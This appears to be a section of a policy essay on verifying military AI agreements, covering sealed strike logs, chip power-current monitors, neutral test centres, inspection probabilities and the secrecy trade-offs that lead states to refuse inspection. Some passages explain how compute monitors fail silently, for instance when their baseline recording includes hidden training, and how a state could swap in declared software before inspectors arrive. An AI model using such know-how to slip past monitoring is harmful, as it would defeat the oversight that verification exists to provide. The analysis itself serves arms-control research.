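A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the record since the hash was computed, but not that the record was true. If the console named officer 7 in the record while that officer was asleep, the false entry will still match its hash. A forger can also change a record before the hash exists, so the glass box should compute the hash at the moment of the command.

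The hash also does not show that the log is complete. Numbering the records and including each record's hash in the next would expose a deletion from the middle, because every later hash would stop matching. But an attack ordered from a console without a glass box would leave no gap in the log. Gubrud and Altmann therefore put a second box on the weapon, which records the time of each shot and receives a copy of the console's hash, so that a shot without an earlier order can be detected.

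The weapon's box has two weaknesses. A drone that explodes on its target destroys the box too. Jamming can also stop the hash from reaching the drone, and an army is most tempted to let a drone attack autonomously when its link is jammed. The south would then have a shot with no matching order, which could mean either that the drone attacked autonomously or that the message was lost.

Suppose none of this goes wrong and the north opens the record of a strike on a southern radar truck. The record shows that officer 7 approved the target two minutes before the shot and how long the officer looked at the screen, which may be the most useful detail. An approval after three seconds is weak evidence of human judgement, although a state that expected to open its logs could tell its officers to wait before pressing the key. Gubrud and Altmann wanted commanders to have enough information to judge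 a target without relying on a machine's assessment. An officer who sees only boxes drawn by software around possible tanks would not meet that standard, even if the log were complete.

### Measuring the chips

Most recent research concerns the data centres where companies train and run large models. The RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check these centres. One uses security features in the AI chips, another records the traffic between chips, and a third measures physical signals such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

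Researchers favour monitoring chips because inspectors can count them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) uses the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency as a guide, and those safeguards depend heavily on accounting for nuclear material. Such accounting can reveal diverted uranium as a shortfall in the stock, but it would not reveal a copied AI model, because the original stays in place. The chips that train and run the model are the nearest equivalent to the uranium.

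*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a laboratory test of one of the physical methods. The verifier clamps a sensor to the power supply of a single AI chip to record the current. The operator has declared that the chip only answers users' requests or sits idle. Software learns the electrical pattern of this permitted work and raises an alarm when the current looks different for several seconds. Kimpson hid 188 short episodes of forbidden training among the permitted work. The monitor found all of them, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

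The monitor needs no examples of cheating, which is an important advantage. Kimpson reports that detectors in two earlier experiments learned from labelled examples and correctly identified training in 97% and 98% of cases. In one of those experiments, detection fell to 43% for a disguise the detector had not seen before. But Kimpson tested only one chip running one small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the monitor.

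The sensor distinguishes training a model from running it, but the larger difficulty for military use is telling apart tasks that both involve running a model. A southern general wants to know whether the north's software is choosing targets or ordering fuel. Kimpson did not test whether the current differs between such tasks.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records the data entering and leaving a group of chips, so that both sides can later compare the record with the declared work. This could reveal more than a current sensor, but the design is still an outline, and the stored traffic of a military data centre would be valuable to spies.

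These methods apply only to sites inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for AI agreements and concluded that, as the computing power needed for a violation fell, hidden sites would be the first to escape control. They cite an estimate that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 leading AI chips. The research group Epoch AI used public sources to locate sites holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million such chips. It looked only for large sites, so a determined search would find more.

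Training a model to recognise vehicles in aerial photographs takes far less than 10 megawatts, since engineers can do it with a handful of chips in an ordinary office. Monitoring data centres is therefore more useful for the large language models in decision-support systems than for the software on a drone. Even for large language models, it is hard to separate military computing from civilian computing. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a plan to track how much computing power each country uses for military AI, much as inspectors track nuclear material. That total would not have included the computing power used to train Claude, which a private company trained for the general public before the Pentagon used it in Maven.

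### Testing a model without seeing it

Harack and colleagues describe a way to examine software that neither side wants to show the other. Both states build and guard a neutral data centre. The north deposits a hash of its image-recognition model in advance. Later it sends the model itself, encrypted so that the south cannot see it, and the southern engineers send test pictures that are kept secret from the north. The neutral computers confirm that the model matches the hash, run it on the pictures and release only the result, for example that it mistook two of 100 ambulances for military trucks.

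This would be much better than a staged demonstration, because the south chooses the test. It doesn't solve the problem of the altered update, since someone must still check that the drones carry the model that was tested. The south could also learn the model's weak points by running many similar tests, so the agreement would have to limit the number of tests. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to run such a centre securely for politically sensitive work.

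### Twenty visits to a hundred sites

Inspectors can rarely visit every site. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year in early 1963 to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. The two sides did not agree, and the treaty they signed that August left underground tests legal.

The value of extra visits is easy to calculate if inspectors choose sites at random. Suppose the north has $N$ drone sites, of which $k$ break the rules, and inspectors visit $n$ different sites. The number of ways to choose $n$ sites is $C(N,n)$, and $C(N-k,n)$ of those choices include only innocent sites. The chance of visiting at least one guilty site is therefore

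$$P = 1 - \frac{C(N-k,\,n)}{C(N,\,n)}$$

If five of 100 sites are in violation, visiting 20 at random gives about a 68% chance of finding at least one violation. Three visits would give 14% and seven would give 31%, so the gap between Moscow's and Washington's positions would have made some difference, but both chances would have been low without seismic evidence to guide the inspectors.

The formula assumes that the north can't influence which sites the inspectors choose, and that they recognise a violation when they see one.

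| Situation at 100 sites | Chance of finding at least one violation |
|---|---|
| Five violations, 20 random visits | 68% |
| Five violations, 40 random visits | 93% |
| One violation, 20 random visits | 20% |
| Five violations, 20 random visits, inspectors recognise half of those they visit | 41% |
| Five violations, 20 random visits, inspectors recognise a tenth of those they visit | 10% |
| The north may close ten sites and has put all five violations there | 0% |

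An inspector who looks at a missile will almost certainly recognise it. For software, the chance may well be closer to one in ten, and in that case giving inspectors something they can recognise, such as a hash of the declared code, achieves more than sending more inspectors. If 12 of a country's 240 patrol drones carried an undeclared version of the software, inspectors who hashed the code of 40 randomly chosen drones would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of the 12, as long as their device read the memory correctly.

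Inspecting a random selection of drones can also fail to reveal undeclared software if the state has advance notice. It can reinstall the declared software on every drone in an hour, whereas it cannot move a missile silo in a day. Inspectors should therefore wait until they are standing next to the drones to say which ones they will inspect.

Random visits have a political advantage too, because no state has to accuse another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state has ever demanded a challenge inspection, the kind that follows an accusation. AMC Insights (2026), a proposal for an AI treaty, observes that such inspections tend to go unused when the suspect has a powerful protector. It recommends that unusual computing activity trigger a visit automatically. That might work for a data centre with sensors, but a field unit with a few drones would have no comparable trigger.

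### What exists and what is on paper

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the hardware methods most needed for treaties, such as meters inside chips and proof of how a developer trained a model, are still in research and development. Most methods for verifying AI in weapons are at the same stage.

| Method | What exists | What is missing for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Shows of new conventional weapons under the Vienna Document | Trials that the visitors choose |
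| Managed access | Inspection rules for chemical weapons | Drones with a separate, readable weapon-release system |
| Sealed logs | Hashes and time stamps, in everyday commercial use | The glass box, and an organisation to hold the hashes |
| Current sensors | A test on one chip | Tests on whole data centres and against a cheat who adapts |
| Traffic recorders | A schematic design | A working device that both sides trust |
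| Security features in chips | "Confidential computing" in some leading AI chips | Assurance that the chip's maker has hidden nothing in it |
| Neutral data centre | A proposal | Nearly everything |

Devices outside the chip will probably be ready before features built into it. Harack and colleagues estimate that states could develop and install some of these devices within months if they worked hard, whereas a new chip feature would take years to spread. A rival would also struggle to trust such a feature, because nobody can check the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

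Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them nearly ready to use, although their effectiveness would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were. They are less promising for military systems than for companies, because an engineer who tells a foreign government that the army's drones can fire autonomously risks a trial for treason.

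No single method covers a drone at every stage from manufacture to firing, so most researchers would combine several. In a later article, *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann add routine inspections and national intelligence to their logs. They expect this combination to make cheating too risky to be worth an uncertain military benefit, though they do not claim it would catch every violation.

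### How much proof a neighbour needs

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator whom Mittelsteadt quotes, held that verification is good enough if it reveals a militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond. By that standard, many confidence-building measures need little verification. For example, if the north reports a runaway drone and the south keeps its defences ready while it checks, a false report gains the north almost nothing. European states announced their military exercises to each other for 11 years before they agreed on compulsory inspections.

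A state needs more proof when it lowers its guard because of what it has been told. Suppose the south would like to stand down some border batteries if the north keeps armed autonomous drones out of its 100 sites. Being caught unprepared would be 50 times as bad for the south as keeping the batteries on alert for no reason. The south should therefore stand them down only if it puts the chance of a violation below about 2%.

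The south initially thinks there is a 10% chance that five sites are breaking the promise, and inspectors then find no violations. If they visit 20 sites at random and recognise every violation there, the chance falls to 3.4%, which is still too high for the batteries to stand down. With 40 visits it falls to 0.8%, which is low enough. If the inspectors recognise only a tenth of the violations at the sites they visit, 20 clean visits lower it only to 9.1%. Newspapers in both countries would still report that the drones had passed, although the south would have learned almost nothing.

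False assurance can be worse than no inspection. In the 1980s the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings at a site they had been visiting. The earlier inspection reports had been accurate about the declared material, but governments had taken them as evidence that Iraq had no weapons programme.

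Kimpson measured the same danger in an automated monitor meant to detect hidden training on a chip. When the recording of permitted work was incomplete in one way, the monitor raised an alarm almost constantly while the chip was idle. Kimpson calls this a loud failure because any verifier would notice it. When the recording was incomplete in a different way, the alarm threshold rose too far and the failure was silent. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training and raised no false alarms, so to the verifier the operator appeared to be complying.

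Giving the monitor a sample of known training exposed that fault, because the monitor flagged only 0.17% of it. But this control can miss other faults. In another test, Kimpson let forbidden training make up about 5% of the recording used to set the threshold. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of openly run training, so it would have passed the control, but it no longer detected one disguised form. Verifiers therefore need to supervise this first recording at least as closely as the months of monitoring that follow, and to test the monitor with disguised training as well as openly run training.

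Inspectors can also limit false assurance by reporting only what they checked. Southern planners can use a statement such as "We hashed the code of 40 drones out of 240, chosen by us on the day, and all matched the declared version." The inspectors could not have seen enough to report that "the north's drones are under human control."

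## Secrecy and the reasons states refuse

A state that keeps its promises may still turn inspectors away, because what they learn could help an enemy attack it. Iraq, for example, had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors, and senior American officials took this as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) offers another explanation, that Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors because it feared their visits would endanger the regime. Nearly all the visits it obstructed were to sensitive places such as Saddam Hussein's palaces and the Special Security Office. Inspectors had good reason to see both, since the palaces were large enough to hide weapons work and the office was responsible for concealing it. But Saddam lived in the palaces, and the office also ran his personal security.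 The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and reportedly used the visits to contact people plotting a coup. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

Coe and Vaynman call this problem the transparency-security trade-off. Monitoring has to reveal enough that a state that cheats would expect to be caught, but not so much that the other side would gain more from attacking, or from building weapons to exploit the weaknesses it has seen, than from keeping the agreement. If no level of access meets both conditions, the two states will not agree, even if both would gain from a deal.

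The trade-off disappears when a state can catch cheating without the other's help. In the 1920s and 1930s the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, because spies and newspapers could easily spot one under construction. They failed to limit armies and air forces, where limits would have required inspectors. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, a problem the head of its navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". It worried about friends seeing this as well as enemies, since France might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to defend it.

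### The room for a deal

The following example is a simplification with invented numbers. Coe and Vaynman themselves use a bargaining game with many rounds. Let $\tau$ be the chance that southern inspectors catch the north if it cheats. If cheating gains the north $G$ when it succeeds and costs it $L$ when it is caught, cheating does not pay as long as

$$\tau \ge \frac{G}{G+L}$$

With a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, the probability of detection must be at least 0.4. More access also lets the south see more of the north's defences. Suppose peace is worth 6 to the south, and an attack guided by what its inspectors have seen is worth $10\tau$, where $\tau$ is the level of access. Above 0.6, the south would rather attack, so the north will refuse that much access. Any level between 0.4 and 0.6 suits both states.

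AI could raise the first figure. If the north could make its whole drone fleet autonomous overnight, it might gain 7 from cheating before the south could respond. Detection would then have to reach 0.7, above the limit of 0.6, so no deal would be possible.

| Case | Detection must reach | Disclosure costs too much above | Is there room for a deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
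| AI makes cheating more rewarding | 0.7 | 0.6 | No |
| The same, but inspectors see less that would help an attack | 0.7 | 0.8 | Yes |
| A promise only to announce drone exercises | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes |

The last row shows why confidence-building measures, which need little proof, can survive where arms control fails.

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, a strong temptation to cheat never rules out a deal by itself. If openness carried no military risk, the north could admit more inspectors until cheating could not succeed. This assumes that enough access would expose any violation, which is plausible for weapons factories but much less so for software that its owner can delete in minutes. For some promises about AI, the probability of detection might not reach 0.7 even if the north gave inspectors full access.

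The INF Treaty shows how negotiators can overcome objections based on secrecy. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". American officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors could have studied American radar and stealth technology. In the second round, Washington proposed stationing inspectors at only one missile factory, with a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the design of the others. Soviet political leaders also concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with hiding incompetence than with protecting military power.

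That sensor gave both sides what Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) calls "demonstrable control", meaning that the host can limit what a monitoring tool collects and confirm that the limit holds. A fixed camera allows a good deal of this control. A human inspector allows less, because the host can confiscate notes but can't stop the inspector from looking around or remembering what was there. AI allows the least of the four technologies in the study. It speeds up analysis, but the inspected state cannot tell what a secret algorithm might infer from the data. Vaynman therefore expects AI to make agreements less likely overall, even though it makes monitoring more effective.

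### Two tests for dual-use technology

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) assess technologies with both military and civilian uses by how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart and how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors need more access. If the technology is everywhere, that access exposes more unrelated secrets. Technologies with both problems fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

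They rated 24 weapons technologies, some of which moved between categories over time. Five fell into the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970. Of these, states agreed to limit only biotechnology, in the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. In 1978 and 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons. Moscow wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which could in principle have attacked satellites. Washington insisted that the shuttle was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

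The same nuclear plant can make reactor fuel or material for bombs, but it is usually separate from the rest of the armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from nuclear plants, but they did not mention any wider military risk. Many governments have accepted inspections on similar terms.

The pattern fits the theory well, although Vaynman and Volpe had to rate the technologies using their own judgment, and some of the groups contain only a few technologies. They expect military AI to fail both tests. But "AI" covers very different things, so applying the tests to particular systems is more useful.

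| System | Can outsiders recognise the military use? | What else would an inspector learn? |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | Hardly. Similar models count parked cars and parked tanks. | Which sensors supplied the pictures, and how to fool other programs built on the same model |
| Targeting system | Yes, once inside, because it matches targets to weapons. From outside, it is software on ordinary servers. | Data sources, plans, and the position and readiness of units |
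| Patrol drone | In part. Large armed drones look military, but small ones resemble commercial models, and autonomy is invisible. | Its radio links, cameras and weak points, but much less if the south only watches it fly |

The image classifier fails both tests. Vaynman and Volpe left such components out of their data because they are not weapons by themselves and states have less reason to limit them. The targeting system is easy to recognise, but only after an inspection that no army would allow. The drone does better if the rules cover what it does in the air. Vaynman and Volpe recommend the same approach for AI in general, managing behaviour rather than capabilities. But the other side can then respond only after the damage is done, which is tolerable when a drone strays across a border but much less so when a targeting system's first visible error may be a strike.

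### What the secrets are

Suppose southern experts could examine the image classifier that the north uses along the border. The test pictures would show how much detail northern satellites can see. The training pictures would show which southern vehicles the north had photographed, and a picture from inside a closed depot would reveal that the north had a spy there. The company that built the classifier would worry that a southern competitor might copy its methods. Chemical companies had the same concern during the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention and pressed for limits on inspections.

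Failure rates are especially dangerous to disclose. Say the classifier misses 5% of tanks in clear weather and 40% in snow. If the south sent 50 tanks towards the border, the north would expect to detect 47 or 48 on a clear day but only 30 in snow. If the north published both figures, southern generals would know to wait for snow, and the north might need another winter's pictures to fix the fault. A peaceful neighbour could use the same figures to understand the north's mistakes, but the north cannot control how the south uses them.

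American officials had a similar worry in 1979, when they feared that the Soviet Union had obtained secret details of US reconnaissance satellites. If Moscow knew what the satellites could see, it could hide weapons better. Members of Congress questioned whether satellites would still be enough to check compliance with SALT II, the missile treaty the two countries had just negotiated.

Admitting false alarms is usually safer than admitting missed tanks. If the north says that its software sometimes mistakes farm machinery for armour, the south learns why a northern patrol might appear for no obvious reason. But even this disclosure carries a risk, because the south could park tractors near the border to keep northern analysts busy.

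### Why leaders refuse

The same degree of openness can harm one state more than another. A state with 500 drones at 20 bases risks little if a rival learns the layout of one base, whereas a state with ten drones at a single base could lose them all in an attack. Weisiger's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues similarly that monitoring and security are harder to combine when nuclear forces are small. A weaker state may also depend on its rival overestimating it, as Britain did.

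Secretive governments see another imbalance in mutual inspections, which reveal more about them than about open societies, where a free press already reveals much. During the Cold War the United States thought its openness put it at a disadvantage, which is partly why it pressed for inspections and the Soviet Union resisted them. The leading state can also have reasons to refuse. Daley points out that a country expecting a lasting lead in AI gains little from an agreement that lets its rival learn of each advance.

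Leaders also dislike appearing restrained. Michael Horowitz said of the United States, "We never like saying that we won't do things", at a 2021 panel recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). The panel was discussing a report by a commission Congress set up to study AI and national security. The commission wanted to show rivals that the United States would move fast and to reassure everyone that the country would be careful. Helen Toner, another panellist, said several people she had spoken to that week had mainly noticed the speed and thought the report strongly favoured autonomous weapons.

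Opponents at home can then demand stronger proof. Daley describes a possible loop in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and critics use those doubts to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying.

If Washington values a safety channel more than Beijing does, Beijing can suspend it to put pressure on Washington, as it did with military talks in 2022. A government can also become too attached to a negotiation. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American institute sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington avoids confronting violations in order to protect the negotiating process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

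### What the three governments say

*The United States* speaks most favorably of openness. When it proposed the AI incident channel in September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "moving from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers was very important, War on the Rocks reports. At the CNAS panel, Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute called Washington's public directive on autonomous weapons an important transparency measure, although it drew a lot of criticism abroad. Horowitz suspected that some critics did not believe American statements about such weapons. The openness mostly concerns policy, not the performance of systems such as Maven.

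*China* puts more emphasis on intentions. Its 2021 position paper listed the "undermining of strategic mutual trust" among the dangers of military AI. Its account of the September 2026 summit said that the two countries could "exchange views" on AI's risks and benefits and prevent its misuse, which does not oblige China to disclose anything about its systems. Chinese diplomats have long taken a similar line on nuclear weapons, arguing that openness about policy matters most and that countries with smaller arsenals should not have to reveal as much about their forces as those with larger ones. This is a reasonable concern for the weaker side, but it is also convenient for China as it builds up its forces.

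Russia mostly defends each state's freedom to decide, and its delegates have argued in the UN talks on autonomous weapons that governments should choose their own forms of human control. Its recent record on older confidence-building measures is discouraging, since it has left the Open Skies Treaty and stopped sharing data under the Vienna Document.

All three governments are willing to discuss principles, but none seems to have offered a rival any figures on how often its military AI fails.

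### Do modest measures change anything?

Horowitz told the CNAS panel that he doubted the prospects for formal arms control on AI, since nobody had arms control for electricity, but thought states could still "buy down risk" through transparency, shared standards and rules of conduct. Argüello (2026) also defends modest steps in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, arguing that rivals can want more predictable behaviour without trusting each other, and that a crisis is the worst time to build a communication channel.

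Marie-France Desjardins, whose categories CNAS borrowed, is much more sceptical. *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* (1996) argues that enthusiasts have oversold these measures and underrated the obstacles. The measures require as much effort and careful negotiation as other ways of managing relations between states, and can fail just as easily. According to the Stimson Center's *The Preconditions of Confidence-Building* (1998), Desjardins also noticed that specialists tended to relabel many government initiatives as confidence-building. This makes the record hard to judge, because almost any friendly act can count as a success.

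Historians of Cold War Europe also disagree about how much these measures achieved. SIPRI's *Confidence- and Security-building Measures in the New Europe* (2004) credits them with a real part in easing tension and avoiding conflict. *The challenges and contradictions in European confidence- and security-building* (2024) finds little evidence that they persuaded either side of the other's good intentions, and notes that military exercises remained a source of conflict. Both may be right, because a Soviet officer could believe a notice about a NATO exercise and still doubt NATO's intentions.

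It is also hard to tell whether confidence-building measures prevent crises, because states often adopt them when relations are already improving. The Helsinki Final Act came during détente, and the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspections under Mikhail Gorbachev. Suppose relations are improving in 50 of 100 pairs of rivals and getting worse in the rest, and that 40 of the improving pairs adopt a measure, compared with 10 of the others. If crises occur in 10% of the improving pairs and 40% of the others, whether or not they have a measure, then 16% of the pairs with a measure will have a crisis, compared with 34% of those without, even though the measures have no effect.

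| | Pairs | Crises | Share with a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a measure | 50 | 8 | 16% |
| Without a measure | 50 | 17 | 34% |

In this example, the measure seems to halve the number of crises but has no effect. A fair test would compare pairs of states whose relations were equally bad, and nobody seems to have done this on a large scale for confidence-building measures.

Arms control agreements have been possible both when relations were tense and when they were better, according to another War on the Rocks article that looks beyond the US-Russian case. Using data and case studies, Vaynman's 2026 book finds that political uncertainty at home, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings then protect themselves with lightly monitored deals, while those that expected deception take a calculated risk on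 intensive verification. If that also holds for military AI, a new leader in one country may do more to make an agreement possible than friendlier relations would.

A frightening accident may change governments' positions less than people expect. Weisiger doubts that the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War made governments much more open to arms control. The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue after the false report about the Chinese ship, but no public evidence shows that the report was the reason.

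Desjardins's doubts are more convincing against the hope that such measures will turn enemies into friends than against narrower claims, such as the claim that a complaint can stop a dangerous practice. Soviet ships stopped harassing American vessels after a protest in 1983, when relations were very poor, so improving relations are unlikely to explain the change.

### Ways to reveal less

*Delay* works when a secret loses its value over time. A drone's position last month is nearly useless to an attacker, but a camera's blind spot remains useful until someone fixes it. The north should therefore publish a failure after correcting it, rather than after a fixed number of months. Replacing the software does not guarantee a correction, because a new version trained on the same pictures may still miss tanks in snow. Data that seems harmless today may also become revealing later. Daley warns that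 a rival can store it and analyse it with better AI.

*Aggregation* hides details in totals. If it snows on one day in five, the north can report that its classifier misses 12% of tanks over the whole year, without revealing that it misses 40% in snow. The south then learns less about when to attack, but also less about when to expect mistakes. Repeated totals can still reveal the details they are meant to hide. Suppose the north reports 60 false alarms a month from six bases, and the total falls to 38 while one base is closed for repairs. The south can guess that this base normally produces about 22. Daley identifies the same danger in monitoring civilian AI, where a series of summary reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs its experiments. The parties should therefore test what a series of reports reveals before they agree to exchange it.

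*A third party* could see everything and report only whether a state complied. In principle this removes the trade-off, but both sides must believe that the monitor is honest and that no spy has infiltrated it. The CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq gives a suspicious government good reason to doubt the second point. A neutral monitor that held both countries' AI test results would also be an obvious target for hackers. It would be safer if it collected less, using simple instruments that both sides understand. The network that monitors for nuclear tests benefits from having members who know how the sensors work and have practised inspections together. For AI, Daley cites experiments that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that such methods would withstand a determined intelligence service.

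*Disclosing procedures rather than performance* is the easiest remedy to start with. Argüello proposes exercises, incident simulations and reviews of each other's national rules, none of which requires a state to reveal sensitive capabilities. The north could explain who approves a target and what evidence that person must see, but keep the classifier's error rates secret. But procedures can also help an attacker. If the south knows that approval always takes at least six minutes, it can plan to move its launchers every five. The north should therefore leave out the timing, and accept that the south will know who approves targets without knowing how well that person decides.
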